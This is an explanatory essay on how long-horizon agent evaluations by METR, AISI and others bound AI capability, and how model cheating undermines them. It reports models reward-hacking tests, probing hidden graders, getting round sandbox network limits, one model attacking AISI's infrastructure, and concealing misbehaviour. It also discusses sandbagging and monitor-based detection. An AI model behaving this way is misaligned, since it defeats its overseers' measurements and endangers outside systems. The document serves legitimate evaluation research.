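# Long-horizon agent evaluations as limits on AI capability when models act outside the scope of the test

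## How a test score becomes a claim about what a model cannot do

A long-horizon agent evaluation tests whether an AI model can use software tools, over many steps, to complete a task that would take a skilled person hours or days. AI companies run these evaluations on their own models, and outside bodies such as the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also run them. A good score is evidence of what a model can do. Developers and evaluators also conclude from repeated failures that a model cannot do some dangerous thing, such as take over a company's network without human help. Those conclusions became harder to defend in 2026, when several models broke the rules of their tests, got into computers outside the test environment, or produced results that evaluators could not reduce to one score.

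### What the tests look like

Long-horizon evaluations test an agent, which is a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory. Evaluators run the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching anything outside. They also set a scope for each task, which defines the systems, tools and methods the agent may use.

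*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes an ordinary software task that takes a person about 56 minutes. The agent gets example files that show data before and after a change of format, and it has to work out the conversion rules and write a Python script that applies them. METR's basic harness lets the model run Python code and shell commands, so the model usually reads the files, writes a draft, runs it, looks at the errors, and keeps revising until it submits. A program then checks the output. Longer tasks have much the same form. In one that takes a person eight hours, the agent has to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, without breaking any of the tool's features.

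Hacking tests often take the form of capture-the-flag, a standard exercise in computer security. The agent has to find a hidden string of characters, the flag, by breaking into a simulated system. In a simple case, the agent might receive the address of a web server inside the sandbox. It scans the server and finds a login page that passes whatever a visitor types straight into a database query. It types a fragment of database code that logs it in as administrator, opens a file that only the administrator can read, copies the flag and submits it. The scoring program only has to compare the submitted string with the correct one. A match shows that the agent obtained the flag, but not how it did so. *Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025) lists such exercises among AISI's automatically graded tests. For more open-ended work, the institute uses cyber ranges, which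 are simulated computer networks that the agent has to attack.

### Capability, propensity and the two bounds

A model's capability is what it can do under the most favourable conditions, while its propensity is what it tends to do under given conditions. A model that refuses to break into a web server has shown a propensity, and it may still have the skill to break in. An agent that is supposed to get a flag by attacking a login page, but searches the scoring program's files for it instead, has also shown a propensity, and its attempt doesn't show how well it can attack login pages.

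Success and failure are different kinds of evidence about capability. An agent that breaks into a server once has shown that it can break into that server, which sets a lower bound on the model's capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) treats such a success as conclusive but warns that it may not carry over from one setting to another. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions correctly will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but that prediction does not cover real networks, which are not drawn from the set.

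An upper bound is a level that the model does not exceed, and failures alone cannot establish one, however many there are. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. When a project named Naptime gave the same model a better harness, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Anyone who had read the 5% as a limit would have been wrong by a factor of twenty.

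Barnett and Thiergart conclude from cases like this that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has drawn out everything a model can do. That seems right if the bound has to follow from the scores alone, but less clearly so if it may also rest on premises that evaluators can check, more or less well, in each case. Barnett and Thiergart allow a similar argument about misuse by people, where evaluators need only be better than the attackers at drawing out what the model can do. They do not think this argument works for a model acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no evaluator had found.

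### Why developers want upper bounds, and why they switch safeguards off

The demand for upper bounds comes largely from safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies tie their precautions to capability thresholds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how a developer names a level of capability that would make severe harm possible, then tests the model on proxy tasks, which stand in for the harmful activity, to learn whether the model is near that level. To go ahead with ordinary precautions, the developer needs the tests to show that it is not. Since nobody can run the tests constantly, the developer picks a test result that should appear while the model is still some months, or some amount of computing power, short of the threshold. This gap is the safety buffer. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone knows how wide it is,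 because the warning signs and the dangerous capability could appear at the same time.

The negative answer then goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. A safety case is an inability argument when its main claim is that the model cannot do the dangerous thing.

Safeguards on public products make it hard to tell whether a model is unable to do a task. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters (called cyber classifiers when they target hacking) that block many of the requests and answers the training misses. A model with these safeguards might fail a hacking task because it lacked the skill, because it refused, or because a filter blocked it. Evaluators therefore often test without the filters, and sometimes use a version of the model that has had no safety training.

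A second reason to test models before safeguards go on is that safeguards fail. D'Cruz and colleagues report that AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. Somebody could also steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it without filters. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) defends this testing as preparation for the worst case, even if attackers are extremely unlikely to get round the safeguards. The testing carries a risk, because an unfiltered model is working on offensive tasks while the test runs, and much of the protection for everybody else's computers comes from the sandbox.

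### Five premises

To get from "the agent failed these tasks" to "the model cannot do this dangerous thing", an evaluator needs something like the following.

- *Effort*: the model tried as hard as it can, with adequate tools and budget.
- *Scoring*: pass and fail reflect the capability meant.
- *Coverage*: the tasks reach the dangerous level and the routes open in real use.
- *Conditions*: the test is at least as favourable as real use, including the number of agents.
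- *Records*: runs are separate and their logs are accurate.

If one of these is false, the failures support only a weaker limit, or none, but the model is not necessarily dangerous.

GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% showed that Effort had failed because the model's tools were inadequate. Elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capability with prompts, tools, budget or further training, is meant to prevent such surprises. Effort can also fail because the model gives up. Kwa and colleagues sorted 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and found that in half of them the agent had abandoned the task early, submitting either nonsense or work it had not checked. They add that o1's failures were on harder tasks than the older comparison model's, which may partly explain this result. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would be worse, since more tools and a bigger budget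 would not fix it. D'Cruz and colleagues found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but as of December 2025 they had no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously.

A score can understate or overstate what an agent can do. Kwa and colleagues turn every result into a pass or a fail, so an agent that gets most of the way through an eight-hour research task usually scores the same as one that did nothing. An agent may also pass by a shortcut, such as finding the answer key, and that pass does not support a lower bound on its ability to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its measurements, describes a check in which language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, people read them, and reviewers settle any change of score. Scoring a run with a shortcut as a fail does not support an upper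 bound either, because nobody then knows whether the agent could have done the task honestly.

Coverage is the hardest premise for evaluators even to state. Thresholds tend to be abstract, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, and ethics or cost may rule out staging the whole harmful activity. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) requires either that the tests cover every relevant capability or that developers have good reason to think a model that does badly on the existing tests would also do badly on the missing ones. A cyber range can miss a relevant capability if its scope is too narrow. Many real break-ins start with a deceptive email to an employee, and if the range forbids such emails or has no employees, a model's failure on it doesn't show that the model couldn't break in that way.

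Real attackers may have more time, money and agents than a test allows, and Conditions fails if any of these would help. METR limits the time and the number of tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) for each run, and afterwards checks whether the token limit was high enough. A limit that suits a measurement of ordinary software skill may not suit a claim about a well-funded criminal group.

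The records premise matters because the evidence for the other premises comes mostly from the logs. A reviewer who wants to know whether an agent gave up early or found the answer key has to read what it did. If the agent could edit the log, or act where no log was running, the review is weak evidence. Separateness matters for the arithmetic, because sixty runs in which each agent can read notes left by the previous one are closer to a single long run than to sixty independent ones.

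### What a run of failures proves

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of success on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that the failures leave plausible, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a model fails all n runs of a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is close to 3/n once n is above 30 or so. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. No successes in 60 runs therefore puts the success rate below about 5% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty series of 60 runs would consist entirely of failures.

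With few runs, the bound is very loose. METR runs each task six times, and AISI repeated most tasks in its trends report ten times. By the exact formula, six failures in six runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 39%, and ten failures in ten runs with a rate of up to 26%.

The 5% from 60 failures is a rate per attempt, so the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. An attacker who can start 50 independent agents, each with a success rate just under 5%, has about a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. This is why the Conditions premise includes the number of agents.

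The 5% bound also requires the 60 runs to be independent, and they may not be if they consist of six runs on each of ten tasks. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the variation is therefore between tasks, so a sixth failure on the same task adds little information beyond the first five. If runs on the same task always had the same result, the 60 runs would contain only ten independent observations, and the bound on the model's success rate on a new task from the same pool would rise from 5% to 26%. The formula gives no bound for tasks from another pool or for runs under other conditions.

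### The time horizon

In most long-horizon tests, the agent passes some tasks and fails others. METR summarises the results in a single number, the 50% time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model is estimated to succeed with 50% probability. The length indicates how difficult the task is, not how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

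To get the lengths, METR pays professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Kwa and colleagues then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of h and β are those that best match the results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

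In an invented example, an agent makes 60 runs at each of five task lengths. Length is measured on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so each doubling counts as one step. A curve with h = 2 hours and β = 0.6 fits the results well.

| Task length for a person | Passes in 60 runs | Success rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 46 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 39 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 30 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 21 | 35% |
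| 8 hours | 14 | 23% |

The 50% time horizon is two hours. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the predicted success rate is σ(0.6 × −2) = σ(−1.2), or about 23%. The 80% horizon on the same curve is about 24 minutes, roughly one-fifth of the 50% horizon. That gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The invented agent still completes nearly a quarter of the eight-hour tasks, so its two-hour horizon is not a ceiling. Extending the curve to 16 hours gives a success rate of 14%, but the agent never attempted a task that long, so the figure depends entirely on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape. That assumption sometimes fails. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with an estimated horizon of 59 minutes. The model succeeded on around 60% of tasks lasting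 one to two hours, which should have put its horizon higher, but it failed every task lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

The human times are another weak point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. The time it takes for the best models' horizon to double changed by less than 10% in every variation. Kwa and colleagues had likewise put more trust in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon. The more reliable slope is useful for forecasting, but a safety threshold concerns the level a particular model has reached, which is less certain.

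By 2026 the suite had also begun to run out of hard tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a larger version in January, it conceded that the suite still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. From May, its results page carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model passes nearly every task, the fitting procedure has few failures to work with, and the top of the model's range goes unmeasured. In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the new suite has far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one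 of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The rule of three applies to this count of zero successes, but how low a ceiling it sets depends on how many independent designs the models produced and whether they had the tools and budget to do their best.

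## GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's software tasks: one model, three scores

In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was not yet public, at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the runs in which Sol cheated. Sol cheated often enough to make the estimates vary this widely, and METR did not trust any of them. METR (2026) published the results on 26 June and concluded from other evidence that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

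### How Sol cheated

OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model and to a version that METR calls "railfree", which presumably lacked some of the usual safeguards. METR could also read Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes as it works, which helps a reviewer tell a deliberate shortcut from an accidental one. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up Codex, its coding harness, and updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR risk report.

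METR then ran Sol on the task suite it had introduced in January. METR defines cheating as a model raising its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. The definition concerns only what the model does, so a reviewer can apply it without deciding whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

METR gives two examples. In one task, Sol made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests used to decide whether its work passed. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

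METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run on its ReAct harness, a simple setup in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate measures Sol's propensity to cheat under one set of conditions.

OpenAI saw related behaviour in coding tasks taken from its own employees. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about one in 400 of these tasks, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The figure comes from the model's system card, in which OpenAI describes its own tests. This category of behaviour is much wider than cheating on a test, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But OpenAI's explanation, that Sol was too eager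 to finish tasks and read its instructions too permissively, would also fit METR's examples.

METR had dealt with reward hacking before, which means earning a passing score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In January it changed or removed some tasks that were easy to reward-hack, and Sol was tested on this revised suite. METR added another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, to its results page in April. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item by Smith, attributes to METR two preliminary figures for that model, 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours if runs that exploited the test code counted. If those second-hand figures are right, the choice of scoring rule changed GPT-5.4's horizon by a factor of a little over two, compared with at least 24 for Sol less than three months later.

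### What each score assumes

METR's standard method counts a cheating run as a failure. For Sol, METR also calculated the score with those runs excluded and with them counted as passes.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

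The first figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. The last is about four and a half doublings higher and would put Sol far ahead of everything METR had measured. According to Newsroom America, METR's original plot showed the horizon of the best models doubling every four months. At that rate, the choice of scoring rule changes Sol's result by the equivalent of about a year and a half of progress.

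The confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty, because each is calculated under a single scoring rule. The interval of 5 to 40 hours excludes both of the other estimates. Using 40 hours as a ceiling means assuming that Sol could not have done any of the flagged work honestly.

Suppose an agent attempts each of 20 long tasks once. It solves 4 legitimately and fails 6, and reviewers flag the other 10 runs for cheating. If flagged runs count as failures, the success rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%. Discarding them leaves 4 successes in 10 runs, or 40%. Counting them as successes gives 14 out of 20, or 70%.

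The question for an upper bound is how many tasks the agent would have solved if it had kept to the rules. Let q be the share of the 10 flagged tasks that it would have solved honestly. Then

honest success rate = (4 + 10q) / 20

The success rate is 20% if none of the flagged runs would have succeeded without the shortcut (q = 0), and 70% if all of them would have (q = 1). Discarding the flagged runs assumes that q is 0.4, the success rate in the remaining runs. Each way of scoring the flagged runs is therefore a guess about q, and the scores don't show which guess is right. An agent that copies an answer may have been unable to work it out, or may have found copying quicker. To find out, an evaluator would have to close the shortcut and run the task again, and a persistent agent might then find another shortcut.

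The agent's honest success rate could be even higher than 70%. Suppose that in 3 of the 6 failed runs, the agent used most of its budget looking for a shortcut, found none, and had too little left to do the task. Those failures are no better evidence of inability than the flagged runs are. If the agent could have solved all 13 doubtful tasks, its honest success rate would be 17 out of 20, or 85%. The Effort premise fails here as well as Scoring, because the agent did not put its full budget into the task the evaluator wanted to measure.

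The 20% floor also has a weakness, because it assumes that every unflagged pass was honest. If reviewers missed a shortcut in one of those 4 passes, the floor drops to 15%. That is a realistic worry with Sol, because METR lists concealing misbehaviour among the model's undesirable tendencies, based on its own observations and incidents that OpenAI shared.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and flag a legitimate run. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an overview of METR's work, mentions cases from January 2026 in which agents aimed for a score threshold stated in the task, as instructed, and lost credit for it. When the instructions are ambiguous, whether a run counts as cheating depends partly on the reviewer.

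Counting the cheating runs as successes would be reasonable for measuring some dangers. An agent that enters a company's network through an unexpected shortcut has still breached it. But this reasoning applies only if the shortcut also exists outside the test. Sol extracted an answer that somebody had already written down, and in original research nobody has the answer yet. The 270-hour figure is therefore very weak evidence about whether Sol could automate AI research. The flagged runs do show that Sol is good at finding holes in test software, and they give a lower bound on that separate skill.

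### Why discarding the runs is not neutral

Discarding the suspect runs makes the score misleading when the agent cheats mostly on the hardest tasks. It gives the model neither credit nor blame for those runs, which would be fair if cheating occurred at random.

Suppose that 10 of the 20 invented tasks take a person 8 hours and the other 10 take 20 hours, with these results:

| Task length | Solved honestly | Flagged | Failed |
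|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 hours | 0 | 8 | 2 |

Discarding the flagged runs still gives 4 successes out of 10. But 8 of those 10 runs are now on the 8-hour tasks, so the 40% is mainly a success rate for tasks of that length. If the remaining runs were typical for their task length, the agent would solve half the 8-hour tasks and none of the 20-hour ones, for an average of 25% across the two lengths.

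Excluding the flagged runs weakens the evidence for a ceiling on the agent's ability even more, because it removes most of that evidence. Only two runs are left on the 20-hour tasks. Both failed, but by the exact formula for a run of failures, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 78%.

Discarding the runs in which an agent cheated can also bias the results among tasks of the same length. If the agent starts honestly and takes a shortcut only when the work is going badly, the remaining runs are the ones that were going well, and their success rate is too high. The distortion would be smaller if the agent cheated whenever it noticed a loophole, however hard the task.

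METR found that discarding Sol's cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval for the 71-hour estimate is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

### The ceiling of the task suite

The suite could not have set a high upper bound on Sol's abilities even if Sol had never cheated. Lee reported in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the suite's hardest tasks, which made an upper bound difficult to set. Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

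In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were passing almost everything in it. In May, METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert, relaying a report in The Decoder, notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer.

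METR's five longest tasks are too few to put a tight upper bound on a model's success rate at tasks of that kind. If a model failed all 30 attempts, six per task, and the attempts were independent, its success rate would be below about 10% at 95% confidence. If attempts at the same task always turned out the same way, the bound would rise to 45%, so the model could still be able to do nearly half of such tasks. Any flagged runs among the 30 would loosen the bound further. Sol's 270-hour estimate, about 17 times the 16-hour mark, comes from extending the fitted curve into a range where the suite has almost no tasks.

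Small decisions in the analysis also matter more as models pass more of the suite's tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from becoming too extreme. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on older ones. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for the models, but that the steady relationship holds fairly well elsewhere. This gives METR's curve some support for longer tasks, but only at lengths the suite covers.

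Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite has reached its measurement limit only because METR uses a 50% success threshold, and that plenty of headroom remains at 80%. He is right about the measurement, since Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, and METR has dozens of tasks longer than that. An 80% horizon helps people decide whether to rely on the model at work. It is much less useful as a safety limit, because an attacker can discard failed attempts and may need only one success. Even a 50% success threshold is too demanding for that purpose.

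The obvious fix is to write longer tasks, as METR did in the suite that Kinniment and colleagues described in November. Longer tasks let the suite measure longer horizons, but they are expensive to calibrate because it means paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one. METR already uses expert estimates for some tasks where it has no reliable human times. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people changed the models' horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Also, an agent that looks for the answer key in an 8-hour task will presumably do so in a 200-hour one.

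METR's policy is to post an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the number. In August 2026, the latest entry in the log on its results page was still the one for Mythos Preview from 8 May.

### How METR reached a conclusion anyway

From other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, METR judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It therefore concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework.

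This inference also assumes that the best existing models were well short of automating AI research, which METR's summary does not state. The time-horizon suite could not establish this, because it had not put an upper bound on Mythos Preview's capabilities either.

Sol's benchmark scores are evidence against a true horizon of 270 hours, which would be about four doublings ahead of the 16 hours reported for Mythos Preview. Naam cites a rule of thumb that one doubling of the 80% horizon goes with about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI ability. If the rule roughly holds for the 50% horizon too, a 270-hour horizon would put Sol some 20 points ahead, and a lead that large should show up on almost any demanding benchmark. Cheating usually raises scores, so the case against a leap is stronger if Sol also cheated on those benchmarks and still showed no great lead.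 It would be weaker if OpenAI had marked cheating as failure, as METR does, or if Sol had underperformed on purpose.

The trend is more awkward evidence, because developers test each new model partly to find out whether it has departed from the trend. Some models do depart from it. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two months after GPT-5.2, the previous leader, with an estimate twice as high. The trend may also have been steepening. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November, after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But even if horizons doubled every two months instead of every four, four doublings would take eight months, and METR had posted Mythos Preview's result only seven weeks before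 Sol's. A leap to 270 hours is therefore still unlikely on the faster trend, though a little less so.

Later data from OpenAI are consistent with this. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI concludes that people remain central to the work.

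These are a company's estimates of its own progress, and agents in everyday use do not get the careful elicitation that an upper bound requires. Some failures may also be the fault of the people who set the tasks. Even after adjusting for ambiguous and unsolvable requests, Naam finds that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Agents that fail most of the half-day tasks in a laboratory are still far from being able to run it.

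METR's conclusion about Sol looks sound, mainly because full automation of AI research was so far off. The same evidence could not have settled a closer question, such as whether Sol's horizon was above or below 40 hours. As models approach a threshold, a rough argument that the newest one is probably not much more capable than the last will have less room for error. METR's November report on Anthropic already noted signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

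The substitute evidence also depends more on OpenAI than the failed measurement did. METR made the 11-hour and 270-hour estimates from its own runs, but it got the benchmark scores from OpenAI. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential material, and did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

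Companies still decide whether to grant this kind of access, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. For the November report, Anthropic let four METR researchers work on its premises and then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Similarly, METR's Sol evaluation cites benchmark scores in support of its conclusion but does not list them.

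## The UK institute's count of cheating in five models

METR could not settle on a score for Sol because the model cheated so often. On 21 July 2026, less than a month after METR's results, AISI published a count of how often five leading models tried to cheat in its own hacking tests. All five did, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1% of their runs. These rates measure the models' propensity to cheat, not how far the attempts distorted their scores.

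### What AISI counted

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers capture-the-flag tasks, such as exploiting a security flaw or working out how a compiled program works. Under AISI's definition, a model cheats when it tries to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not allow, using an action that is outside the task's scope or breaks a rule. Like METR's definition, AISI's does not require an intent to deceive. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

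A second language model, the monitor, read the reasoning and actions in each run and marked the runs in which the agent had cheated. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. Because the monitor can still miss cases, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

AISI gives the rates in a chart. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* report the same rates, with 475 runs per model. The Decoder gives a count of 67 for GPT-5.4, and the other counts can be calculated from the rates.

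| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating | Share of 475 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 37 | 7.8% |

AISI sees no clear trend between capability and cheating, and infers that a developer's training methods strongly affect how often its models cheat. The rates are consistent with this, since all three OpenAI models cheated more often than both Anthropic models, and the more capable Anthropic model cheated less than the other. But with only five models from two developers, AISI could have detected only a steep trend with capability.

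Some of the differences may also be noise. If all the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about three percentage points for GPT-5.4 and a little less for Mythos Preview. Chance could then explain the order of the three OpenAI models, but not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. The runs are probably not independent, though, because they seem to include repeated attempts at the same tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* puts AISI's suite at 95 narrow cyber tasks, and AISI has reported an average of five runs per task for recent models, which would make exactly 475 runs. If a model tends either to cheat every time on a given task or never to, the margins would more than double, and even the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview might be chance.

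The common kinds of cheating were searching the internet for solutions, probing the evaluation software for the answer, and attacking a system other than the target, including the machine the agent was running on. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while the Claude models more often got round the sandbox's network restrictions. Some models guessed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). A wrong guess doesn't inflate a score, but a flag copied from a website produces a false pass, so two models with the same cheating rate may need very different corrections.

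In the most serious case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that no agent could solve it. One model kept trying, and wrote code that it ran on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert. AISI says no information leaked, but that the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

### Why other counts differ

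In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had searched its own records for cheating and found far less. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that agents succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in open-source software, the rates were 0.1% and 0.2% for two types of cheating. The highest of these rates, all of which are lower bounds, was 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents attack known software flaws.

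Hamin and Edelman call one type of cheating solution contamination, in which the agent obtains information that gives the answer away. On Cybench, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough of a challenge, searched it for text formatted like a flag, and submitted what it found. The other type is grader gaming, in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to disable a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but it kept sending the server random data until it stopped responding.

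CAISI's definition of cheating is broader than AISI's. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* counts an action as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if no stated rule forbids it. But CAISI's percentages include only successful cheating, and it found that failed attempts were much more common. For instance, every model it checked for guessing tried to guess at least one Cybench flag, and none guessed correctly. CAISI's 0.3% and AISI's 14.1% therefore measure different things.

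Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company dreadnode found much more cheating in a larger study of Cybench, *Every Model Cheats* (2026). They ran 22 models on 23 of the challenges, gave them web search, and at first set no rule against cheating. Of the passes, 37.1% involved cheating. They contrast this with CAISI's 0.3%, but CAISI's figure is a share of all logs. The same calculation for their study gives about 15%, which is still some fifty times higher. Newer models and better search tools may explain part of the remaining gap. Another part comes from the criterion, because they mark a pass as cheated if the log contains any sign of cheating, even if the agent searched for the answer, found nothing and then solved the challenge itself.

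They then repeated the test with two instructions. One told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the flag in the test's own files or on the internet. The other listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them meant automatic failure. Attempted cheating fell from 33.0% of runs to 18.6% and then 8.5%. AISI had also tested three of the models:

| Model | AISI | Kouremetis: no rule | Kouremetis: rule | Kouremetis: rule and warning |
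|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

Each of dreadnode's figures comes from only 23 runs, so a single run changes it by more than four percentage points. Still, Opus 4.7 cheated less than GPT-5.5 in AISI's tests but about twice as much in dreadnode's when no rule applied. A model's cheating rate depends on its instructions and tools, so a ranking of models may change if either does.

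*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8, a later Anthropic model, as a baseline on 20 coding tasks and concluded that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported. In dreadnode's tests, the same model had a cheating rate of 65.2% when no rule applied, the highest of the 22 models. Its rate fell to 8.7% under the plain rule and to zero with the warning.

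### Tasks that nobody can solve honestly

All these counts require somebody to judge whether a run was honest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids that by altering the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that correct code fails. In one task, the agent has to write a function that counts the numbers in a range that meet certain conditions. The right count for one range is 2, but the altered test expects 3. An agent that passes must have cheated, for instance by editing the test or by writing code that returns 3 just for that range. AISI's misconfigured task created a similar experiment by accident.

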